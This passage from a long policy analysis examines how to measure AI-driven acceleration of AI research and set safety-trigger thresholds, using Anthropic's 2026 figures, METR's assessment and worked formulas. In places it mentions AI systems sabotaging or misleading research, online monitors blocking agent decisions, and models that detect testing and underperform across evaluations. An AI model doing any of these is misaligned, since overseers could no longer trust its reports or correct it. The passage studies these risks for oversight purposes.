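To estimate from the pace of AI progress how much AI is speeding up research, an assessor needs a long-running measure of capability. One option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year on it. An assessor would extend the old trend, check whether new models rise above it, and then subtract the part of any excess that came from additional compute and staff.

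As an illustration, suppose progress doubles to 2.5 points a month. The gap above the old trend then grows by 1.25 points a month. Suppose also that each reading has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of 1.5 points. Assessors often want a result to stand at least two standard errors from what they expected before they believe it, which here means three points. The gap reaches three points after 2.4 months. The calculation for other speeds is the same:

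| True speed-up | Extra points a month | Months until the gap is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.375 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 0.625 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 5 times | 5 | 0.6 |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the assessor knows the old trend exactly. Even then, a single reading at 2.4 months has only an even chance of exceeding the detection threshold, because random error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Models also arrive in jumps, and three points is 2.4 months of ordinary progress, so a company that brought a release forward by ten weeks would produce the same gap. Waiting for several models would help to rule this out but would use up much of the warning time.

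The index has no natural unit either. The meaning of a 15-point gain depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how Epoch combines them, so twice as many points doesn't necessarily mean twice as much progress in Anthropic's sense. A company would have to choose its measure before any dispute began.

### Why the cause is harder to establish than the gain

Suppose a company achieves Anthropic's 81-fold increase in one year, when compute and algorithms would normally each contribute a threefold gain. Each might have contributed a ninefold gain instead. Or the company might have bought 27 times as much compute while its algorithms improved threefold as usual, in which case the whole acceleration came from buying chips. An outsider who saw only the finished models could not tell which had happened.

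Knowing the compute would not be enough to identify the cause, because a ninefold gain from algorithms could come from AI, a larger research staff or one very good human idea. The causes also interact. Suppose extra chips alone would raise the pace of research to 1.2 times normal and AI agents alone would raise it to 1.3 times, but both together would double it because the agents need chips to run their experiments. The agents' contribution is then 0.3 if the assessor counts them first, or 0.8 if the assessor counts the chips first. Both answers are valid, so a rule that requires subtraction must specify the order.

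Davidson expects the cause to be "pretty obvious" to people inside the company, and suggests randomised trials and staff surveys to settle doubts and show outsiders the basis for the judgment. These methods would measure how much faster people complete particular tasks, but not how much faster the company's models improve.

Anthropic's test sensibly requires only that it be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so the company does not have to prove AI's exact share before it acts.

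### The dispute over 2026

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

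The two statements can both be true. At 1.5 times the old pace, a year's progress takes eight months. People inside a company could well find that drastic even if it is below the company's threshold. OpenAI's claim in the same month to have an AI "research intern" does not settle the question, because it describes the kind of work a model can do, not how fast models are improving.

Epoch's index showed no recent acceleration as of August, but this is only weak evidence against Amodei's claim. In the illustration above, a 1.5-times speed-up that began in June would not stand out until late October. Outsiders also see mostly released models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that this account no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding the newest internal models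 raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

METR published the most detailed outside assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Its interval for the speedup ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. The low end would be modest, close to what the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. The high end matches Davidson's danger threshold, though he counts only software progress and uses an older baseline.

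Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He said in a statement that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If even he cannot say exactly, the cause and size of a speed-up are less obvious to insiders than Davidson hoped. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

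Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it might soon cross its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. It also admitted there that it had not always recognised significant accelerations immediately, as UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed already to have crossed the threshold. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, it announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

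The determination therefore depended on the word "expect". Under a rule limited to observed acceleration, Anthropic would have had to argue about whether 1.9 was close enough to two. A rule that required full automation would not have been triggered. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said on 30 November that AI models still could not build their successors without human intervention.

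## Thresholds on the share of development work done by AI

The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold was about how much AI research had sped up, which even its own researchers found hard to estimate. Measuring an automation share seems to require only a list of tasks and a record of who did each, but the result depends on how much human help disqualifies a task from counting as automated. Depending on that choice, Anthropic's figures for August 2026 give a share of zero, 26% or more than 90%. Even an agreed share is a poor guide to how much research has sped up unless it is clear how long the automated work used to take.

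### Three choices behind a share

To calculate an automation share, a company must choose a unit of work, how to weight each unit, and how much of a unit AI must do before the unit counts as AI's work.

Suppose a team finishes 100 tasks in a month. AI does 80 of them, each of which would take a person an hour, and people do the other 20, which take 20 hours each. The automation share is 80% if the company counts tasks, but only 17% (80 of 480) if it counts hours. A trigger set at 50% would fire only under the first method. The team could also bundle its 80 small tasks into eight larger ones, which would lower the share by task to 29% (8 of 28) without changing how anyone works.

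Hours seem the better way to weight AI's share of development work, but a company can count either the hours people would have needed or the hours its agents ran. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026. By August, agents directed by individual employees were working six times as many hours as those employees, or 86% of the combined hours. The same agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six-to-one figure includes that waiting, AI's share of the active hours is about 55%. Neither percentage measures how long people would have taken to do the same work.

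Deciding who did a task is harder still. An engineer may describe a feature, an agent may write it, and a second engineer may find a mistake that would have broken it. The company could credit the task to AI because the agent wrote all the code, or to people because they decided what to build and checked whether it worked.

### What code shares leave out

The automation figure that companies publish most readily is the share of their code written by AI. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase at over 80% in May 2026. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generated 50% of new code at Google. These figures do not establish that Anthropic has automated more of its AI development than Google has, because Anthropic counted merged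 code while Google counted new code, and Google's engineers also work on products such as maps and email.

Writing code is also only part of building a model. Anthropic divides the work into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. A company could automate all of its coding while people still chose every experiment.

AI also makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because much of the extra code would have very little value. Anthropic's later figures are consistent with this: merged code rose eightfold, but output rose only fourfold by the research staff's own estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic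 in October 2026* (2026) put the improvement in the models themselves at roughly twice the old rate. These figures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose, but the gain is smaller for output than for code, and smaller still for model improvement.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to cover the rest of the work with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents measures of how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic built a prototype called the R&D Automation Index.

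The index uses a scale of automation levels from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put the solution into use, with no person involved.

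According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. A 50% trigger would therefore have fired if it counted collaboration, but not if it required AI to lead.

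The ratings could be wrong in ways that matter for a trigger. Agents log almost everything they do, while a researcher may settle the direction of a project in a conversation that nobody writes down, so work records could make AI's part look larger than it was. Using Claude as the rater creates a separate problem. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of a standard method. A newer model might also apply the scale differently, which would change the share even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could check the ratings by having one model rate the February and August records again, and by asking people to rate a sample without seeing the model's answers.

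Even with some error in the ratings, a rise of 25 points in six months is fast. A straight line through the two figures reaches 50% in about February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches it in about October 2026. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year.

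### From share to speed

There is a simple formula for how much a given share could speed up the work. Suppose a project used to take one year, and AI takes over a share *s* of that time and does its part *k* times faster than people did. AI's part now takes *s/k* of a year and the human part still takes 1 − *s*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speed = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s/k*)

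However fast AI becomes, the project takes at least as long as the human part, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *s*). Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share done by AI | AI 3 times faster | AI 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10 |

Anthropic considers its bottleneck in human code review a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

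The share in the formula has to be a share of the time the work used to take. In the example of the 100 tasks, AI has removed at most 80 of the 480 hours, so the team can work at most 1.2 times faster. Using the share of tasks, 80%, would give a limit of 5 times.

The formula also provides a check on proposed thresholds. Davidson thought tripling the pace of software progress would probably require AI able to automate more than 75% of research tasks. If those tasks took 75% of the time, AI would have to do them nine times faster to triple the pace, so his two numbers are at least compatible. Doubling the pace, which is where Anthropic set its acceleration threshold, would require AI to do at least half the work. A share trigger meant to warn of a doubling would have to be set below 50%, and well below it if the company needed time to react.

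### Why 26% could go with a doubling

The formula gives a limit of 1.35 for a share of 26%. But METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, all of which is above the limit. Part of the acceleration may have had other causes, but METR attributed most of it to AI.

The most likely explanation is that the 26% leaves out most of AI's help. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone, and the index puts that assistance at AL3. The formula can include it by giving each kind of work its own speedup. Suppose the work that Claude leads goes ten times faster and the 10% below AL3 goes no faster. The 64% in between would then need to go only about 1.7 times faster for overall speed to double, which is a modest gain for work in which AI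 does large chunks. A trigger that counted only AI-led work would therefore have missed most of the acceleration.

This calculation assumes that the index measures a share of hours and that progress is proportional to work done, and either assumption could be wrong. Much of AI research is waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If people work for six days of a ten-day research cycle and the experiment runs for the other four, automating 100% of the labour would make the cycle at most two and a half times faster. Only more chips or experiments that need less computation could shorten it further.

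People disagree a great deal about how much this matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood guesses that making each researcher five times faster would be enough, and cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eight times. Neither side used the simple formula, but it helps show where they disagree. By that formula, human work used to take up about 62% of the time if making staff five times faster doubles the pace, and about 51% if doubling takes a fortyfold gain. A fairly small disagreement about what holds research back can therefore make the required productivity gain eight times larger.

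Later evidence favours Redwood's side. In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. By then, progress had roughly doubled. If employees overestimated their gains, as people often do, the true figure is even further below 40. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the polls were informal and AI did not cause all of the doubling.

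The formula also fails when AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done. A team with 100 hours of necessary work might use AI to add tests and charts that would have taken people another 100 hours. AI now does half of all the work, so the formula allows for a doubling of speed, but the necessary work still takes 100 hours. The extra tests may save time later if they catch a serious mistake, but not if nobody reads them. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. That is a fair objection to any rule that infers a speed-up directly from the share, but it seems too harsh when the share is used as a warning sign, since a large rise is still a reason to investigate.

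Supervising AI also takes time. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of Anthropic's interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. If AI did half of a project instantly but people spent a tenth of the original time supervising the AI, the project would go 1.67 times as fast, compared with twice as fast if no supervision were needed.

### Other ways to measure automation

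Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and recommend using them together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. Five of them would be plausible inputs to a trigger:

| Metric | What the company would record | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of AI R&D spending | Chip prices, or one very large training run |
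| Researcher time | Hours spent on research itself and on directing or checking AI | New priorities, or thinking done away from a screen |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers in each team | Funding and the job market |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as starting a training run | Staff who play down their reliance on AI |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage or mislead real research | Better detection, or a looser definition |

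Capital share is attractive because companies already keep accounts, and an auditor can check a payment more easily than a judgment about who led a task. But it measures automation only indirectly. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $8 billion on computing has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even though people still do the same tasks.

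To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. A shift from writing code and running experiments to prompting AI and reviewing its output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would also show whether people were still checking the results, which the share of work done by AI does not show on its own. However, researchers may dislike being watched, and the software cannot measure how hard they are thinking.

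A trigger based on falling headcount could give little warning. Human work may become more valuable as AI takes over everything around it, so a company might keep hiring researchers until shortly before it needs none.

Subversion incidents are evidence of a danger that the share of work done by AI doesn't measure. An AI system that leads 20% of the research and sabotages some of it is more worrying than one that leads 60% and follows instructions. Chan and colleagues want companies to record how they discovered each attempt, how severe it was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The incident count will be too low if some systems avoid detection. It can also rise because monitoring has improved, so penalizing companies for a high count would give them a reason to monitor less.

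Raj reports Anthropic's September figures, which show about 30,000 agents working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor blocked one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for August, or over 21,000 in the month, though not all of these were necessarily attempts at subversion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. A regulator worried about losing human control may learn more from those 50 transcripts than from the 26% figure.

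### Removing the people

Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who thought Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold, measures automation by how much progress depends on human staff rather than by counting tasks. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) calls AI R&D fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% after the leading AI company fired all of its technical staff. She admits that this number is fairly arbitrary.

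She also describes three milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" when research would continue without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders a computer.

The effects of removing people and of removing AI need not add up to 100%. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery but by 100% without people, because tractors and combine harvesters do not run a farm by themselves. Likewise, AI could do 95% of a laboratory's work, measured in hours, and still fall short of adequacy if all of that work depended on the 5% it could not do.

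For a trigger about AI systems that build their successors, Cotra's test of whether AI research could continue without people is better than asking what share of the work AI does. It is also far more demanding than the definition of automation in *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. That definition covers any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, even modest assistance. Cotra's test is impractical, however, because no company will fire its researchers to run it. In April 2026 she thought that AI had not reached adequacy and that research without people would stop within weeks, but she would not have been very surprised to be wrong. She also points out that nobody would notice when AI first became adequate, because nobody would hand over research to systems that could barely do it.

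A company could try a smaller version, for example by keeping people off a few projects for a month and comparing the results with similar projects. This would test whether AI can continue those projects without help. It would be weaker evidence about a whole company, where agents would also have to choose projects and divide up chips. The experiment is risky because it removes the human supervision that a trigger is partly meant to protect, so it would need harmless projects and close monitoring.

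### When a high share becomes costly

For now, a high automation share is mostly good publicity. A company that sells coding agents benefits from reporting that its own engineers rely on them, and Anthropic was preparing to go public in the autumn it published its index. These incentives give reason to suspect that any bias in the figures makes them too high.

If a high share led to a restriction, companies would benefit from keeping theirs low. Suppose a rule restricted any company whose AI led more than 25% of its R&D. A company at 26% could get down to 24% by having an employee approve about one in 13 of its AI-led tasks halfway through, so that those tasks counted as collaboration. This would add some real oversight if the employees checked the work properly. If they approved everything without reading it, the share would fall without any improvement in oversight.

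The company could also make AI's share look smaller in less visible ways. It could measure the share by number of tasks if the remaining human tasks were small and numerous, or by hours if they were few and long. It could stop listing a job as research once AI did all of it. That might happen without intent to deceive, since Chan and colleagues note that researchers may stop reporting the gains from an automated task once they no longer think of it as part of their job.

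Published figures can be too low even without such a rule. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This weakens the assumption that companies will always exaggerate how much AI is doing for them, but it is not evidence of gaming, since a company may also hold back figures to protect trade secrets.

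None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google research thresholds described above uses a percentage of work as a trigger. The closest are Google's, which depends on whether a model could completely replace a team, and Anthropic's, which depends on whether it could replace all research staff. Neither depends on the share of work the model is actually doing. Anthropic's index has no stated consequence, although the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor it. Anthropic also expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. Laws don't seem to use such a trigger either. Chan and colleagues mention a mandatory minimum of human involvement in AI R&D only as something policymakers may need to decide on.

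If a government wanted such a rule, the safest version would probably use the share to trigger an investigation and base any restriction on what the investigators found. It would weight tasks by the hours people used to need for them, count collaboration as well as work that AI leads, and have someone other than the company choose the sample and the rater. The list of tasks would have to stay fixed long enough to compare one year with the next. But AI changes what researchers do, so after a few years the rule might be measuring work that hardly anyone still does.

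## Setting the number: safety margins, test intervals and the cost of errors

A trigger's value has to be low enough to leave time to act, whether it is a test score, a research speed-up or an automation share. Karnofsky writes in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment that a developer would probably have to pause development once a model shows signs of approaching the threshold. Those signs must appear earlier if the quantity grows faster, the developer tests it less often or the safeguards take longer to put in place. How strong the signs must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

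### Where to put the warning line

Suppose a quantity doubles every *D* months, the developer tests it every *T* months, and the safeguards take *R* months to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning line on the day of a test. The quantity then grows for *T* months before the next test, and for another *R* months while the developer installs the safeguards. To stay within the threshold throughout, the line must be no higher than

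threshold / 2^((*T* + *R*)/*D*)

If *D* is four months, *T* three and *R* six, the quantity doubles 2.25 times in the nine months of *T* and *R* combined. It grows about 4.8-fold, so the line can be no higher than 21% of the threshold. If *D* is seven months and *T* and *R* are unchanged, the line can be as high as 41%.

The best-known estimates of *D* are for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on its first set of tasks. The revised set gave 89 days for the period since 2024. The post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the revision shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025)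 gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of 2025. The table shows the highest safe line for each estimate, with *T* at three months and *R* at six, and applies it to a hypothetical threshold of 160 hours, about a month's work.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Highest line | Line for a 160-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, first tasks, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 41% | 66 hours |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 36% | 57 hours |
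| METR, first tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 32% | 51 hours |
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | 135 days | 24% | 39 hours |
| METR, revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 23% | 38 hours |
| METR, revised tasks, since 2024 | 89 days | 12% | 19 hours |

A developer that relies on an old trend can run out of time. If it sets the line at 41% of the threshold and the doubling time is really four months, the quantity reaches the threshold about five months after passing the line. Three of those months may pass before the next test, leaving about two months for work that takes six.

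It is easy to assume too long a doubling time. According to the post *METR time horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but that estimate rested on six data points. Later data supported a faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts of software engineering ability made just a month earlier felt much too conservative. A cautious developer would use the shortest doubling time the data plausibly support rather than wait for certainty.

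Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues the opposite: METR's tasks are too tidy, and real work is much harder for AI. He looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, and points out that it grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That would allow a higher threshold, but the growth rate depends on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. At these lower success rates, task length more than doubled in seven months. A hacker who can try an attack many times needs only occasional success, so a cyber threshold should use the faster trend. Naam's figure is more relevant to a threshold on replacing researchers, who have to be reliable.

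Six months is a realistic figure for *R*, if anything slightly short. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could match all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways around its chemical and biological filters. It planned to take until January 2027 and finished in October, after seven and a half months, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A developer has to set the line before it knows how long the work will take. With *D* at four months and *T* at three, the planned time would put the line at 10% of the threshold and the actual time would put it at 16%.

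Temporary measures can help if safeguards take too long to install. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to reduce the risk by other means if it could not install the required safeguards immediately. The company can also hold the model back. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safeguards could keep up. Holding a model back limits what outside users can do with it, but an unreleased model can still speed up AI research.

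The formula also assumes that the test is accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound of METR's estimate was 2.3 times the central figure. Allowing for an error that large would lower the line from 21% to 9% of the threshold. Reactor engineers similarly set automatic shutdowns below the true limit because instruments can be wrong. Better tests may not arrive soon, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

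Epoch's index rises by about 15 points a year rather than doubling, so a developer that needs nine months' notice would set the line 11 points below the threshold. A success rate can't exceed 100%, but the odds of success can keep doubling. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. For a threshold of 50% success, nine months' notice would require a line at about 21%, which the agents had already passed in March.

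### How often to test

Testing more often allows a higher line. With *D* at four months and *R* at six, the line is 12.5% of the threshold if the developer tests every six months, 21% if it tests every three and 30% if it tests monthly. Even continuous testing would raise the line only to 35%, because the safeguards would still take six months.

METR's template limits the interval between tests to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute, whichever comes first. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit normally applies. If the rate of progress doubles, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and the compute limit brings the tests forward, as Davidson recommends when progress speeds up.

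However, a compute rule has a gap if one training run increases effective compute tenfold and the developer tests only the finished model. METR's template therefore requires a safety case before the run. The developer uses scaling laws, which predict performance from compute, to show that the new model won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. It may not train beyond the amount its committee and an outside organisation have approved. Testing saved copies of the model during the run would show whether the prediction was wrong while the developer could still stop.

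An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also required a full assessment after six months or a fourfold increase. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether it had passed either limit, while a reply argued that this already meant an assessment at least every six months. The wording matters because a company that checked every two months could go almost eight months between assessments. The exchange also included a dispute over whether Anthropic's report on Claude 3 Opus had called a threshold a mere "yellow line". If a company treats a value as a warning and outsiders treat it as the limit, they will disagree about whether exceeding it breaks the company's promise.

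Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) schedules risk reports by time rather than by increases in compute, with one published every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The 30 days start at the determination, not when staff start using the model, so a slow determination delays the analysis.

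Testing a model only before public release is too late for thresholds on AI research, since staff may have used it for months by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment and lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A warning line doesn't help if a model is below it at one test and past the threshold at the next. Davidson added his task-based warning sign for this case.

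Outside testers usually take longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come some time after a release, or not at all. METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A quantity that doubles every four months grows by more than half in that time, so anyone who relies on such an assessment should add its length to *T*.

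### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fire when the model has not crossed the threshold (a false alarm) or fail to fire when it has (a miss). Setting the trigger lower makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, so the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed. If the developer acts, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_false, with probability 1 − *p*. If it does nothing, it pays the cost of a miss, C_miss, with probability *p*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to

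*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless pause, the developer should act once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

This is a good reason to act when a company "cannot rule out" a capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. A developer that sees a 10% chance that its model is over the threshold would be right to add the safeguards, even though it would be wrong to announce that the model has crossed. Anthropic has said that its biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). In that position, a company that waits until it is 95% sure is treating a needless pause as 19 times as bad as a miss, a ratio few people would defend for biological weapons. "Cannot rule out" still needs a number, because no test brings the probability to zero, so a literal reading would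 set off the trigger for every model.

The same rule applies to METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. The estimate's interval implies a roughly 40% probability that the speed-up was at least twofold. If METR's measure matched Anthropic's definition, the company should have treated its threshold as met unless a needless response would do more than about two-thirds as much harm as failing to respond to a real crossing.

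People disagree far more about how bad each error is than about the arithmetic. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a needless pause should pause when the probability that a pause is needed reaches 33%, while someone who thinks it is 200 times as bad should pause at 0.5%. Both would pause a model at 50%, but they would disagree about one at 10%. Better tests can sometimes settle the disagreement by moving the probability outside the range between their thresholds, even if neither person changes their mind about how bad the errors are.

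A company also bears most of the cost of a delayed release, while a pandemic or a cyberattack would mostly harm other people. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, a ratio of 20 would become a ratio of two, and the company would wait until the probability reached 33%. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company set the ratio.

Companies have a serious counterargument to pausing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argues that stopping while other laboratories continue could make the world less safe, TuttoTech reports. If a pause would prevent only half the harm because rivals carry on, the probability needed to justify it rises from 5% to 9%. If a pause would make the harm worse, no probability justifies it. The argument has much less force against better filters or security, which a company can add without giving up its lead.

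### Combining indicators

Suppose a developer has two independent tests. Each flags 70% of models that have crossed the threshold and 5% of those that have not.

| The trigger fires if | Crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone is positive | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two tests is positive | 91% | 9.75% |
| Both tests are positive | 49% | 0.25% |

With either test enough, the trigger misses a crossing only if both tests fail, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

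Whether one alarm out of two tests should fire the trigger depends on how likely a crossing was beforehand. If the developer started at 30%, one clean test lowers the probability to about 12%, still above the 5% trigger, and a second lowers it to 4%. Either alarm should therefore fire the trigger. If the developer started at 1%, one alarm and one clean result leave the probability at about 4%, so a single alarm isn't enough. A sensible company would require both alarms while its models are far from the threshold and accept either as they get closer.

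Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. METR's template treats a model as possibly dangerous if it reaches the set score on any listed benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks and a 5% false alarm rate on each, 40% of harmless models would be flagged. That rate is tolerable if the first consequence is more testing, but not if it is a halt. Repeating a single test monthly at the same 5% rate gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, if the errors are independent.

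Real tests are not independent. Poor prompts may lower a model's scores on every test, and a model that detects it is being tested may hold back on all of them. Suppose such a problem hides a fifth of crossings from both tests, and each test independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but the two together catch 79%, compared with 91% if they were fully independent. A second test is most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. A trial with human novices therefore adds more to a multiple-choice exam than another exam would, and Davidson's pairing of a task test with a measure of actual progress has the same advantage.

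### Lifting a restriction

A developer might lift a restriction because the safeguards are ready, which is how a halt ends under METR's template, or because the alarm was false. Showing that an alarm was false takes more than one good result. If the probability of a crossing was 10% before one of the 70% tests came back positive, it is 61% afterwards. Clean results on a second, third and fourth independent test lower it to 33%, then 13%, then just under 5%. A company that resumed work after one clean repeat would be accepting a one-in-three chance that the model was over the threshold. It should also count every repeat, since it could otherwise keep testing until it got the answer it wanted.

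The threshold for lifting a restriction should be lower than the one for imposing it. Otherwise small errors could switch the restriction on and off while the model stayed the same. Davidson adds that a company that decides to proceed after an alarm should prepare a new, harder test that would make it pause again.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses its AI research threshold, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. A rival's progress can therefore end the delay even if Anthropic's own model is no safer, which was not the case under the 2023 policy.

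## Measuring capability from outside the company

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of capability from outside the AI companies, and one proposal would have developers halt when it passes two months. The measure is good at showing that models are improving quickly. But using it as a trigger also requires telling whether a model has crossed a specific threshold, and by mid-2026 METR's estimates for the best models had become uncertain by a factor of several.

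### How METR estimates a time horizon

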